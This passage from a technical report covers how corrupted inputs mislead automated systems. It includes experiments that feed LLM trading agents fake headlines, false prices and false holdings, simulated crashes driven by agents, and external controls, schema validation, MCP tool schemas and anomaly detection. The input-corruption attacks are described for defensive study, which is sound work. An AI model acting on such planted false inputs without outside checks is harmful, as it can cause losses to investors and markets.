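| Fake news | +5.26% | +5.83% |
| False trades added to the agent's records | +1.88% | −0.17% |
| False report of current holdings | +9.83% | −61.02% |

The large loss at the bottom right occurred because the procedural agent's lookup of its holding in one stock always returned the same positive number, however much it had already sold. The agent therefore sold more at each rebalancing. The simulation allowed short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and has to buy them back later, so the agent built up a large debt in shares while the market was rising. Its $5,000 shrank to $1,929.

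The adaptive agent received the opposite error, a holding that always read as zero. It therefore kept buying the same stock, and because the stock rose, it earned more than it had with correct data. The corruption caused no loss, but only by luck. At its peak the agent had 63% of its portfolio in one stock, compared with 39% in the clean run, and it could have lost heavily in a falling month. Over so short a period, the size of an agent's positions is a better guide to the damage than its profit.

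In another experiment, Yan and colleagues fed false prices to the adaptive agent. Microsoft appeared to fall by 61% to $200 and Apple by 60% to $100, and the agent spent 78% of its cash on the two stocks. The next day the prices appeared to recover, and the agent sold everything. Both decisions made sense given those prices. But on the third day the agent added a mistake of its own by acting as though it still owned nine Apple shares it had already sold.

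Yan and colleagues conclude that agents that follow fixed procedures withstand false news better but are more vulnerable to false records of their own holdings. The evidence on false news is weak. They ran no procedural agent with genuine news, and with fake news it earned several times as much as it had with correct data in the other experiments, which is poor evidence that the news had little influence on it. They also report only one result for each condition, and Kraishan's fault-free runs often ended differently, so the smaller gaps in the table could be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 61% loss, particularly because the mechanism is clear.

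### One headline and hundreds of agents

Wang and Saxena studied what happens when many agents trade the same stock. They first tested how three models, gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash, respond to news. They gave each model 108 market situations, three times each. In each situation, the model held 300 shares of a stock, received the recent prices, and had to buy, sell or hold. Half of the situations included an unsourced report that the company was under investigation for accounting irregularities.

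When the report appeared, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding. Without the report, Luna never traded, Gemini sometimes bought and sometimes sold, and DeepSeek often sold after a sharp fall if its shares were already worth less than it had paid.

The researchers also replayed real hoaxes, including the 2013 tweet with "Barack Obama" changed to "the President". DeepSeek sold in 99% of cases and Gemini in 96%. Luna almost always held, usually answering that the report needed confirmation. When the researchers restored Obama's name, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. Gemini had apparently learned about this hoax in training, which would not help it with a new one.

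Despite Luna's caution with some other sources, all three models sold every time on a fake press release from 2000, which had cut the market value of the company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. Perhaps it seemed more credible because it looked like the company's own announcement. The models couldn't look anything up, so the test can't show whether they would have checked the news if they could.

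Wang and Saxena then built a simulated market for a single stock worth $100. Up to 800 agents each held 300 shares and decided whether to trade once every four minutes, with the same probabilities as the models in the first test. Other traders, who knew the true value, bought when the price was too low. For every dollar that the price fell below $100, they bought 80 shares per second. The price therefore settles roughly where their buying matches everyone else's selling:

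fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second ÷ 80

If someone sells 120,000 shares evenly over ten minutes, or 200 per second, the formula gives a fall of $2.50. The simulation produced a fall of 2.6%. After a fake headline, 400 agents sell about 112,000 shares within a single four-minute cycle, or 467 per second, and the formula gives a fall of about $5.80. The simulated price fell further, to a low that averaged 9.6% below the true value, probably because the orders also arrive unevenly.

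The headline itself lowered the price by only 0.1%. The price crashed, meaning it fell by at least 5%, in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200, and 100% with 300 or more. It soon recovered, as it did in 2013, but with 400 agents the investors ended up with 5.2% less than if they had kept their shares.

The agents did damage even without false news. Outside selling alone would have caused a 9.2% fall, about the size of the 2010 flash crash, but 400 DeepSeek agents deepened it to 17.3%. They read the real market price, so their input was not corrupted. But the price had fallen partly because of their own sales, and they treated the fall as a reason to sell more.

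The results depend on how closely the agents act together. When each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of headline runs, although 600 still did in 97%. Splitting each sale into four smaller orders prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400. A deeper market takes more agents to crash. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents were enough, which Wang and Saxena compare to about 1% of the AI trading accounts that the brokerage Robinhood reported in September 2026. But those accounts would all have to hold the same stock and respond in the same way, and real agents vary more than the ones tested.

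### Limits outside the agent

An agent that trusts a false report will often make a reasonable decision based on it, so markets also rely on limits that apply whatever the agent decides. Wang and Saxena looked for such limits in 15 academic designs for language-model traders. None of the papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model to respond. Seven of the designs had published code, and none of it enforced a maximum position or loss outside the model. One paper described a risk-management agent that was missing from the released code. These designs are research prototypes that aren't connected to a broker. Anyone who used them for real trading could add limits, and the broker would apply some of its own.

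A position cap, which limits how much an agent may own or owe, would have stopped the procedural agent in *TradeTrap* long before its average exposure exceeded six times its capital. But the program that enforces the cap has to read the true holdings from the broker. If it uses the same false record as the agent, it will approve every sale. A cap also doesn't stop an agent from selling what it owns, which is all the agents in the simulated crash did after the headline.

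A price collar rejects an order if its price is too far from a reference price:

|order price − reference price| ≤ k × reference price

A broker can apply the same rule to a market order, which has no price limit, by setting a maximum price. With k at 5% and Berkshire's earlier price of $622,000 as the reference, no client could have paid more than $653,100 on 3 June 2024, and the purchases near $742,000 would not have gone through. But if the reference had been the latest trade, at $185, the collar would have rejected any order above $194.25, including all those at realistic prices. A collar also does not stop a sale at a normal market price that is prompted only by a false headline.

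In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 makes some of these checks compulsory. Brokers with direct access to an exchange must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or look like duplicates. These checks catch many of the orders that a faulty feed might produce, such as one for a thousand times the intended number of shares. They don't examine the reason for an order, so an instruction to sell 300 shares because of a hoax looks like any other. Each broker also sees only its own clients' orders, while a crash like the simulated one depends on the total across all brokers.

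Exchanges can respond to that total by pausing trading. Wang and Saxena tested one such pause, Limit Up-Limit Down, and two controls that a broker or developer could add. A hard limit capped each position at 300 shares and stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3%. An automatic freeze blocked the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within 60 seconds. The table gives the average fall at the lowest point with 400 DeepSeek agents.

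| Control | After a fake headline | After heavy outside selling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Hard limit | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |

The exchange pause did little against the headline because it never began in any of 300 runs across the three models. It compares the price with a five-minute average, and the agents' sales arrived over about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. The freeze used a shorter period and reacted to the first sharp drop. The hard limit was less effective against the headline because the agents sold before any of them lost 3%, but it worked well against the slower selling that followed a price drop.

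The hard limit stopped agents from trading but did not sell their shares. A stop-loss order, which many investors use, sells automatically when the price falls to a set level. When Wang and Saxena gave the agents stop-losses at the same 3% threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each group of sales lowered the price enough to trigger the next.

The freeze also caused false alarms, because the agents' own trading sometimes moved the price enough to trigger it. In an hour with no shock, it halted DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and Gemini agents 2.4 times. A looser threshold reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5 and still gave most of the protection.

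Moonwell had no broker to apply such checks, so any limit had to be built into its own programs or settings. It had a cap on borrowing, which Anthias Labs lowered within minutes, but no comparable control stopped the liquidations. A limit on how much collateral bots could take in an hour would have reduced the loss, but in a genuine crash it would slow the sales that a lender depends on to recover its money.

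## Checks on format, range and freshness

In validation, a program tests each input against stated rules before the agent uses it. The rules usually form a schema, a written description of what the data should look like. Position caps and price collars act later, on a decision the agent has already made.

A person writes the schema by hand or corrects one that a program has inferred from past data. A program then compares each new batch of data with the schema and raises an alert if a rule fails. The alert doesn't show whether the data or the schema is wrong, so someone has to judge whether to repair the data, discard it or amend the schema. For example, a rule that lists a company's six fuel depots will cause false alarms when a seventh opens, until someone adds the new depot to the list.

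### A worked example

Suppose a haulage company has a purchasing agent that fetches diesel prices from six depots every hour and sends the lorries to the cheapest. Its schema has six rules:

- Required fields and types. Every row has a depot, two prices and a time, and the prices are numbers.
- Allowed values. The depot is Leeds, Hull, York, Derby, Crewe or Stoke.
- Range. The price before tax is between £0.80 and £2.00 per litre.
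- Uniqueness and row count. Each depot appears once, so the batch has six rows.
- Freshness. The price is at most an hour old, and its time is not in the future.
- Linked fields. The price with VAT, a 20% sales tax, is 1.2 times the price before tax, allowing for rounding.

At 09:05 the following batch arrives. It contains five faults that the rules catch and one that they miss.

| Row | Depot | Before VAT (£) | With VAT (£) | Time | Rule broken |
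|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leeds | 1.180 | 1.416 | 09:00 | None |
| 2 | Hull | 118.5 | 142.2 | 09:00 | Range |
| 3 | York | (blank) | 1.428 | 09:00 | Required field |
| 4 | Derby | 1.210 | 1.452 | 03:00 | Freshness |
| 5 | Leeds | 1.180 | 1.416 | 09:00 | Uniqueness and row count |
| 6 | Crewe | 1.200 | 1.400 | 09:00 | Linked fields |
| 7 | Stoke | 1.109 | 1.331 | 09:00 | None |

Hull sent its prices in pence. The range rule catches this because the error is large compared with the width of the range. In general, a range from a to b catches every error that multiplies or divides a correct value by k if

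k > b ÷ a

Here b ÷ a is 2.5, so the rule always catches a price per gallon (k is about 4.5) but usually misses a price in euros (k is about 1.15). Moonwell's oracle left out a factor of about 1,960, so even a range as wide as $200 to $20,000 would have caught the error.

In Crewe's row, the linked-fields rule shows that the two prices are inconsistent but not which one is wrong. If the price with VAT were correct, the price before VAT would be £1.167 and Crewe would be cheaper than Leeds, so discarding the row could lose the best offer.

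Stoke's true price is £1.190, but a clerk swapped the last two digits and entered £1.109. The depot's software then calculated the price with VAT from the wrong figure, so the two prices agree. A rule that links two fields can catch an error introduced after one field is calculated from the other, but it misses an error introduced earlier. The agent sends its lorries to Stoke and buys 20,000 litres at £1.190, when Leeds would have charged £1.180. The input error costs £200 before tax.

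A narrower range, from £1.15 to £1.25, would have rejected Stoke's price. It would also reject correct prices as soon as diesel rose or fell by a few pence. Statistical tests can adjust to such changes because they compare each value with recent ones.

### Which forms of corruption get through

Each form of corruption has a rule that can catch it and a common way of getting past that rule.

| Form of corruption | Rule that can catch it | How it gets through |
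|---|---|---|
| Missing | Required field | A placeholder fills the gap |
| Stale | Maximum age | The time shows when a program sent the value, not when someone measured it |
| Wrong unit or scale | Range | The wrong figure is also within the range |
| Duplicated | Uniqueness | The two copies have different record numbers |
| Truncated | Row count | Nobody knows how many rows to expect |
| Correct value, wrong label | Linked fields | No other field ties the value to its label |
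| Plausible false value | Usually none | It satisfies every rule |

*Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (Glock, Wöß and colleagues, 2026) calls placeholders "disguised missing values" and gives the examples of "John Doe" as a name and 1 January 1900 as a date of birth. A rule can ban a placeholder only after someone has thought of it.

The last row of the table shows a more basic limit. In *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification*, Schelter, Lange and colleagues (2018) distinguish syntactic accuracy, which means that a value is one of those allowed, from semantic accuracy, which means that it matches the real world. If a catalogue gives a red shirt's colour as "blue", the entry is syntactically accurate but semantically wrong. "XL" would be wrong in both senses. Format and range checks test syntactic accuracy, so they catch a semantic error only when it also breaks a rule. Several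 of the errors that Tao and Yin planted in tool results, such as a rate with the wrong denominator or a total that leaves out a filter, would rarely break a rule.

### Early systems at Google and Amazon

Companies began automating these checks on a large scale when they came to depend on machine learning. In *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) argued that researchers had focused on improving algorithms and done too little to monitor data, although data errors can cancel out the gains from better algorithms. They described a validation system at Google that hundreds of product teams used to check several petabytes of data a day.

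Google's open-source validator compares summary statistics for a batch with the schema, so it doesn't have to test each row. According to the list of anomalies from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, the validator reports an anomaly if a true-or-false field is stored as whole numbers and its largest value is greater than 1.

Schelter and colleagues built Amazon's system around "unit tests" for data, named after the small automatic tests that programmers write for code. A user might require that every row has a customer number, that no count is negative, or that a video's start time comes before its end time. The system turns each requirement into a measurement, such as the share of rows that satisfy it, and compares the result with a target. The user decides whether a failure produces a warning or an error.

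On a catalogue of 120 million products, five machines computed sets of such measurements in under a minute. The system can also update a measurement without rereading old data, because it keeps the earlier totals:

share of rows that pass = (old passes + new passes) ÷ (old rows + new rows)

It also reports the share for the new rows separately, which helps catch a bad batch. If 10 million old rows all have a price and 1,000 new ones all lack it, the overall share is still 99.99%, but the share for the new rows is zero.

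Schelter and colleagues also tested how well a program can suggest rules. The program examined a tenth of a set of 5,180 Twitter users, and the researchers checked its suggestions against the rest. Nearly all the rules held, but two failed. One allowed only the ten languages in the sample, which covered 99.1% of the remaining users but left out rare ones such as Turkish and Hungarian. This rule still led the researchers to a real fault in the data, which contained both "en-gb" and "en-GB" for the same language. The other rule required every user to have a different number of posts, which was far from true. A second model, which used the column's name, would have dropped it.

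The evidence from everyday use is less precise. Users at Amazon told Schelter and colleagues that automatic checks had reduced the work of inspecting samples by eye and let teams stop publishing a dataset when a check failed. The researchers did not count how many errors the system caught or how many alerts were false.

Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) later developed a method to reduce false alarms, described in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*. At a large technology company, the method's precision, the share of alerts that point to a real problem, was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method. If one alert in five had been genuine with the earlier method, about two in five would be genuine with the new one.

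### Rules written by language models

People who write validation rules by hand tend to miss some. At the Austrian Post, a missing street number or confusing the cities of Linz and Lienz can lead to a failed delivery, and the failures recur until someone adds a rule. Glock and colleagues tried to automate the rule writing. They give a language model a faulty row that has slipped through, along with a description of the dataset, and the model writes rules for Great Expectations, a widely used validation program.

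Four filters then reduce the list. The first removes rules that don't run, and the second removes those that fail to catch the row that prompted them. The third measures how well each rule catches other errors of the same type. The fourth keeps a small set of rules that together catch as many errors as possible without false alarms. The models had often written thousands of rules, but the final sets contained between 2 and 136.

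Glock and colleagues tested three models on five datasets and scored the models' rules by F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alerts that were correct. The average was 0.66 out of 1. The models did best on values with unwanted extra text, such as "1220, Donaustadt" in a postal code field (0.87). They did worst on contradictions between fields, such as a postal code that doesn't belong to the city (0.40). Rules for these contradictions are hard to write because the fields rarely match one to one. Vienna has 23 postal codes, and the code 4232 covers nine municipalities. A reliable rule would need a full list of valid pairs.

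With no false alarms allowed, the final rules caught at least half of the faulty rows in four of the five datasets. In the fifth, which contained tax records, they caught only about 30%, but allowing six false alarms raised this to 99.6%. On flight data, a looser limit caught only 9 percentage points more of the faulty rows and wrongly flagged 6.7% more of the correct ones. The right strictness depends on the data, and someone has to test it on rows with known errors.

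This approach uses the model only when someone needs a new rule. The rules then run as ordinary code, which takes little compute and doesn't expose every customer's address to a language model. But the method starts from a faulty row that someone has found, so an error that nobody notices never leads to a rule.

*Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) avoids this limit by having a model write rules from a description of the data. But the model can produce a rule that sounds technical and has no basis. One sample rule for medical data requires a cell sample's "normal nucleoli" value to be lower than its "mitoses" value. The two values describe different features of the cells, and there is no obvious reason why one should always be lower. An expert would need to review such rules before a hospital used them.

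### Schemas for agents' tools

Language-model agents often call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside programs. Its current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires every tool to have an input schema describing the requests it accepts. An output schema describing its results is optional. If a tool has one, its results must conform to it, and the agent's software "should" check that they do.

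*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools from 195 servers and found no fatal errors in their schemas. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) studied 1,856 tools and found that all had the compulsory input schema, but only 234, about one in eight, had the optional output schema. For most tools, then, an agent's software has no declared format against which to check a result.

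Even an output schema may leave out important details. The specification's example is a weather tool that must return a temperature, a description of the conditions and a humidity figure. The schema requires the temperature to be a number, but "celsius" appears only in a text description, which software does not test. The false 23 in the heating example would pass. Yesterday's temperature would also pass, because the schema has no field for the time.

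*A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) includes examples of both outcomes. In one project, a tool returned a result with missing fields and a badly formatted date, and the check rejected it with an explicit error. In another, a language-model service returned an empty value where a program expected text. The interface allowed empty values, so the result was valid, but the program had not been written to handle them.

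Some newer designs check more than the format. *ToolGate* (2026) gives each tool a postcondition, a requirement that the tool's result must meet before the agent can add it to its working record. If the result fails, the system discards it and tries another suitable tool. If no tool produces an acceptable result, it reports a failure. This keeps rejected values out of later steps, but a false value that meets the requirement still enters the record.

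A postcondition can compare the result with the request. *SHIELDA* (2025), a classification of agent failures and remedies, cites a tool that returned publications from 2024 when the user had asked for 2020. Both years are valid, so a format check would pass the result, but a rule that the years must match would reject it.

Other work checks what the agent sends. *ToolContractGate* (2026) runs ten checks on each request, using an approved description of the tool's interface, and confirms at start-up that nobody has altered the description. This helps when an interface changes but its name stays the same. It would not detect a weather service's switch to Fahrenheit, because the request would not change.

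Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, found a similar limit in a small experiment with one model. Schemas reduced the number of calls that broke the interface's rules, but not the number of well-formed calls that were mistaken. The model completed none of its tasks, with or without schemas, so the experiment can't show whether better-formed calls lead to better results.

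### CrowdStrike's missing field

CrowdStrike's failure in July 2024 shows how a file can pass validation and still crash the program that reads it. The company's security software includes a sensor on each customer's computer. The sensor compares activity on the computer with patterns of known attacks, which CrowdStrike sends out in files. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains what went wrong.

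In February 2024 the company introduced a new type of pattern for detecting attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. A definitions file listed 21 inputs that these patterns could test, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch caused no trouble at first because every early pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches anything, so the sensor didn't read the missing value. The 12 automated test cases also used a wildcard there, so they could not expose the fault.

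On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more patterns, one of which looked for something specific in the 21st field. Both passed the company's validator. When a sensor tried to read the 21st value from a list of 20, it read past the end of the list and crashed. The sensor ran as a driver in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so Windows crashed too.

A bounds check in the sensor would have prevented this by testing whether the requested position was within the list before the program read it. CrowdStrike added one six days later. The program also needs a safe response when the check fails. Cloudflare's new proxy, for example, detected that its feature file was over the size limit but still crashed.

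The validator failed for a different reason. It compared each file with the definitions file, which specified 21 fields, and the tool that engineers used to write patterns relied on the same definitions. The new patterns therefore passed, but nobody had checked the definition against the sensor. CrowdStrike later changed the sensor to supply 21 values, so the definition was what the company had intended, and the mistake was to assume that the sensor already followed it.

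Any validator can be based on its programmer's assumptions in this way. A programmer who believes a forecast is in Celsius might write a rule that accepts temperatures from −30 to 40. The rule would accept the false 23, because it is based on the same assumption as the heating controller. More rules by the same programmer may not help if they are based on that assumption too.

One remedy is to have someone else write some of the rules. Schelter and colleagues found it useful for the producers and users of a dataset to share one validation system, because producers can then run their users' checks before sending the data out. Another remedy is to test an input on the program that will read it. CrowdStrike used to rely on a test of the first pattern of each type, but now tests every new pattern before release. This can expose a file that crashes the sensor, but it wouldn't help with Stoke's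 diesel price, which the purchasing agent can read without trouble.

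## Detecting anomalies by statistics and prediction

Stoke's false diesel price, £1.109 instead of £1.190, passed every rule in the haulage company's schema, but anyone who knew Stoke had charged about £1.19 all morning would have found it odd. Anomaly detection automates this check by flagging an input that differs from past data, or from a prediction, by more than a set threshold.

### Comparing new data with old

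The best-known test is the z-score, which measures how far a new value lies from the average of recent ones:

z = (new value − mean of recent values) ÷ standard deviation of recent values

Suppose Stoke's last seven hourly prices were £1.186, £1.188, £1.189, £1.190, £1.191, £1.192 and £1.194. The false price is more than 30 standard deviations below their mean, and many programs flag any value more than 3 standard deviations from the mean.

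An earlier error can hide a later one, however. If a clerk had typed £1.910 instead of £1.190 for one of the seven prices, the standard deviation would be about a hundred times larger, and £1.109 would lie only 0.7 standard deviations below the mean. A robust z-score avoids this by using medians, which a single extreme value hardly affects:

robust z = (new value − median) ÷ (1.48 × median distance from the median)

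The factor 1.48 makes the result comparable with an ordinary z-score when the data follow a bell curve. Even with the earlier error among the seven prices, the robust z-score of the false price is about −18.

The result also depends on which past data the program uses. The pipeline in *From Ad-Hoc Scripts to Orchestrated Pipelines* raises an alert when the volume of data falls by 90%. This fixed threshold detects a complete failure, but it works poorly for weekends, holidays and gradual declines.

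A mean or median describes only the centre of a batch. If a fault sets half the values in a column to zero and doubles the rest, the mean may not change at all. Other tests therefore compare whole distributions:

- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of last week's orders cost £10 or less and 50% of today's do, the gap at £10 is 0.2.
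- The Wasserstein distance adds up the gaps across all values, so it also reflects how far the values have moved. If every order cost £10 last week and £10.01 today, the KS gap is 1, the largest possible, but the Wasserstein distance is only 1p.
- The population stability index (PSI) sorts the values into bins and adds up (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share) over all the bins.

Small batches can make drift tests unreliable. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 features, drawing each day's batch at random from the same data so that there was no real drift. With the usual threshold of 0.2, the population stability index (PSI) raised a false alarm on all 30 days when a batch had 50 rows, on about 12 days with 150 rows, and on 1.6 days with 200. When 50 rows are divided among ten bins, each bin should hold five,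 and random variation alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18. If any one of the 14 features can trigger the alarm, there will be a false alarm almost every day.

The KS test gave a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 at every batch size, and Singh recommends it as a default. This result is harder to trust because, at the 5% threshold Singh used, chance should produce about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days for a single feature. Singh also writes that a stricter threshold greatly reduced false alarms, but the figures in the tables are identical for both thresholds.

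### How much the batch tests catch

*Failing Loudly*, an early study by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), measured how many altered examples such tests need to detect a change. The researchers altered two well-known collections of small images in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating images or removing some images of a particular object. They varied the strength of each change and whether it affected 10%, 50% or all of the images. Their best method applied KS tests to an existing classifier's outputs for the images. The table shows how often this method detected the change.

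| Change | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten kinds | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Slight noise | 0% | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Heavy noise | 17% | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Images of one class removed | 0% | 7% | 40% | 70% |

Some of the changes the tests detected were harmless. Rabanser and colleagues compared two sets of photographs of objects, taken from different ranges of angles. The test correctly detected a difference, but the classifier worked equally well on both sets.

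Shankar and colleagues tried to flag only the changes that did harm, and their method roughly doubled the precision of alerts at a large technology company. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023), a longer account of the same work, identifies the company as Meta and says the data came from two of Instagram's recommendation systems, each with more than 20,000 features. At a 5% threshold, about 1,000 features per system would be flagged every day by chance alone, which may be why the KS test gave far too many false alarms here.

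The method first groups features that usually rise and fall together. For each feature, it calculates six z-scores, including one for the share of values present and one for the mean, and averages them within each group. It then measures how far the day's averages are from those of the most similar earlier days. A weekend day can therefore match earlier weekend days even if it is very different from the Friday before it.

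Shankar and colleagues set each method's threshold so that it caught 90% of failures, then compared the share of alerts that were real. This share was 2.9 times as high for their method as for the earlier one on the first system, and 1.3 times as high on the second. But each dataset covered only about 30 days, and the first contained only about five failures under the strictest definition. A batch could also count as corrupt because users clicked much less than usual, even if they had really lost interest.

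The grouping also helped engineers find causes. They had spent several days trying to find out why one model had deteriorated, and most of its 10,000 or more features had at least one odd statistic. The most anomalous group contained many audio features, which pointed to a bug in the sound.

### Comparing a reading with a prediction

Batch tests suit a company that retrains a model once a day, but an agent that has to act on a single reading needs a test for that reading. Many robots and vehicles already have the means for one in their Kalman filter, a program that estimates a quantity, predicts the next reading, and corrects the estimate when the reading arrives. The difference between the reading and the prediction is the surprise, ν, which engineers call the innovation. Its expected variance, S, is the uncertainty of the prediction plus the noise of the sensor. The filter rejects the reading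 when

ν² ÷ S > threshold

This is the single-reading version of the formula in *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026). If the filter's assumptions hold, ν² ÷ S follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The designer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate and reads the threshold from that distribution, as *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) describes. For a rate of 0.1%, the threshold is 10.83.

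Suppose a controller monitoring a water tank predicts a level of 100 cm, and S is 4, of which 1 comes from the prediction and 3 from the sensor. If the sensor reads 108 cm, the surprise is 8, and 8² ÷ 4 = 16, so the controller rejects the reading. It would have accepted any reading between about 93.4 and 106.6 cm.

*Physics-informed machine learning for sensor fault detection with flight test data* (2020) describes a test flight in which one of two matching sensors broke shortly before 2,500 seconds into the recording and began to give erratic readings. The filter's measure of its own prediction errors had been negligible until then and grew sharply afterwards. The filter's estimates had often disagreed with both sensors, even the working one. A prediction can therefore reveal a fault without being very accurate, as long as its normal errors are steady.

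The filter needs a realistic value for S. If the true variance of the surprise is 16 when the filter assumes 4, the test rejects 10% of correct readings instead of 0.1%. The surprises must also average zero and follow a bell curve. *Real-Time Sensor Anomaly Detection and Recovery in Connected Automated Vehicle Sensors* (2019) shows that a half-second delay and an imperfect model can shift the average away from zero in data from connected cars. A prediction can also be badly wrong, which led the Hakuto-R lunar lander to reject a correct altitude reading.

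Even a well-set test gives many false alarms if readings arrive quickly. At ten readings a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means 36 false alarms an hour. *Progress-Based Fault Detection* reduces them by declaring a fault only after the test has failed several times in a row. *MEDIC* (2025), a monitoring program for particle colliders, has a false-alarm rate of about 18% for each window of data, and its designers propose the same remedy. If the windows were independent, a given set of five in a row would all be false alarms about once in 5,000 times. But the windows overlap, so one odd stretch of data can affect several, and the real improvement would be smaller. Waiting for repeated failures also delays the response to a genuine fault.

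### Slow drift

A sensor that becomes wrong gradually can pass the prediction test indefinitely. Suppose the water stays at 100 cm but the sensor's reading rises by 0.5 cm each time. With the variances above, the filter moves its estimate a quarter of the way towards each new reading. The prediction therefore starts to rise too, and the gap settles where a quarter of the surprise equals the rise per reading:

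ν = 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2 cm, so ν² ÷ S = 1

After 50 readings, the sensor shows 125 cm and the filter predicts about 123 cm. The controller may open a drain to prevent a flood, although the water has not risen. The test that rejected a sudden error of 8 cm has accepted an error of 25 cm. Without random noise, any drift slower than about 1.6 cm per reading would pass.

The same thing happens with a z-score based on the previous seven days. If a value rises by the same amount, r, every day, the latest value is 4r above the seven-day mean, and the standard deviation is 2r. The z-score is therefore 2 whatever the value of r, and never reaches 3. A steep rise may trigger an alert on its first day, when the recent data are still flat, but a gentle one probably won't.

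Looking at many small surprises together can expose a drift. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, recommends a moving average of ν² ÷ S for each sensor, which should be close to 1 if the sensor is healthy. With the usual noise and a constant surprise of 2 cm, the average would be about 2, a clear difference over 100 readings. The average can also reveal a stuck sensor, which lacks the noise of a working one and repeats the same value until the surprise is almost zero.

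A cumulative sum is more sensitive to small, persistent errors. It adds up how far each reading exceeds a fixed baseline, minus an allowance for normal variation:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + z − 0.5)

Suppose the program raises an alarm when the sum exceeds 5. If a faulty sensor reads one standard deviation too high, no single reading looks suspicious, but the sum grows by about 0.5 each time and passes 5 at around the eleventh reading. A second sum can detect readings that are too low.

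The baseline must stay fixed, because one that follows the data would absorb the drift. But a real change, such as a steady rise in the price of diesel, would make the sum grow in the same way as a drifting sensor. Telling the two apart requires an outside reference, such as a second sensor or a person with a dipstick.

### Why most alerts are false

When corrupt batches are rare, most of a detector's alerts can be false even if its error rates are low. Suppose a detector catches 95% of corrupt batches and wrongly flags 1% of correct ones. If 10 of 10,000 batches are corrupt, it catches 9.5 of them on average but also flags about 100 correct batches, so only about 9% of its alerts are real.

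*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula. Let p again be the chance that an input is corrupted, d the share of corrupted inputs that the check catches, and f the share of correct inputs that it wrongly flags. Then

share of alerts that are real = p · d ÷ (p · d + (1 − p) · f)

The next table shows what happens when one number in the example changes.

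| Case | Alerts | Real alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 109 | 9.5 | 9% |
| Detector catches every corrupt batch | 110 | 10 | 9% |
| Detector flags 0.1% of correct batches | 19 | 9.5 | 49% |
| 100 batches are corrupt instead of 10 | 194 | 95 | 49% |

Catching every error hardly improves the share, but cutting false alarms to a tenth improves it greatly. The last row shows why published results can mislead. Researchers often test a detector on data with many errors, and it will be less precise where errors are rare.

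Computer security has the same problem on a large scale. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) credits the argument to Axelsson, who applied it to programs that detect intruders. It also cites measurements from a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or between 2 and 13 a day, were true attacks.

### What false alarms do to the people who read them

People stop reading alerts that are usually wrong. Shankar and colleagues report that an earlier system at Meta notified an engineer whenever the share of a feature's values that were present fell by more than 30%. It raised so many false alarms that engineers silenced the notifications. Some got better results by adjusting the thresholds by hand, but this took too much work, and the engineers eventually abandoned the system.

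This kind of alert fatigue lowers d in practice. If engineers read one alert in five, they will learn of only 19% of corrupt batches from a detector that flags 95%. A more sensitive detector may therefore lead to fewer repairs if the extra alerts discourage engineers from reading them.

The number of rules can also grow too large to maintain. *AlertGuardian* (2026) found 200,000 alert rules across more than 200 systems at one company, including 59,607 active rules on a single system. People had written the rules by hand, and many thresholds were so sensitive that normal variation triggered them. Some engineers respond by adding exceptions to a rule. *The Exclusion Ratchet* points out that this changes the rule permanently, whereas dismissing an alert affects only that alert.

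Delphi, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that collects public health data, has a system that monitors up to 5 million data points a day. With a z-score threshold of 3, chance alone would flag about 13,500 of these even if the data were perfect and followed a bell curve. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) reports that z-scores produced tens of thousands of alerts a day. Reviewers stopped using them and went back to choosing which data to inspect by intuition, for example after hearing something on the news. They also couldn't tell whether a day with few alerts meant that nothing was wrong or that the thresholds were badly set.

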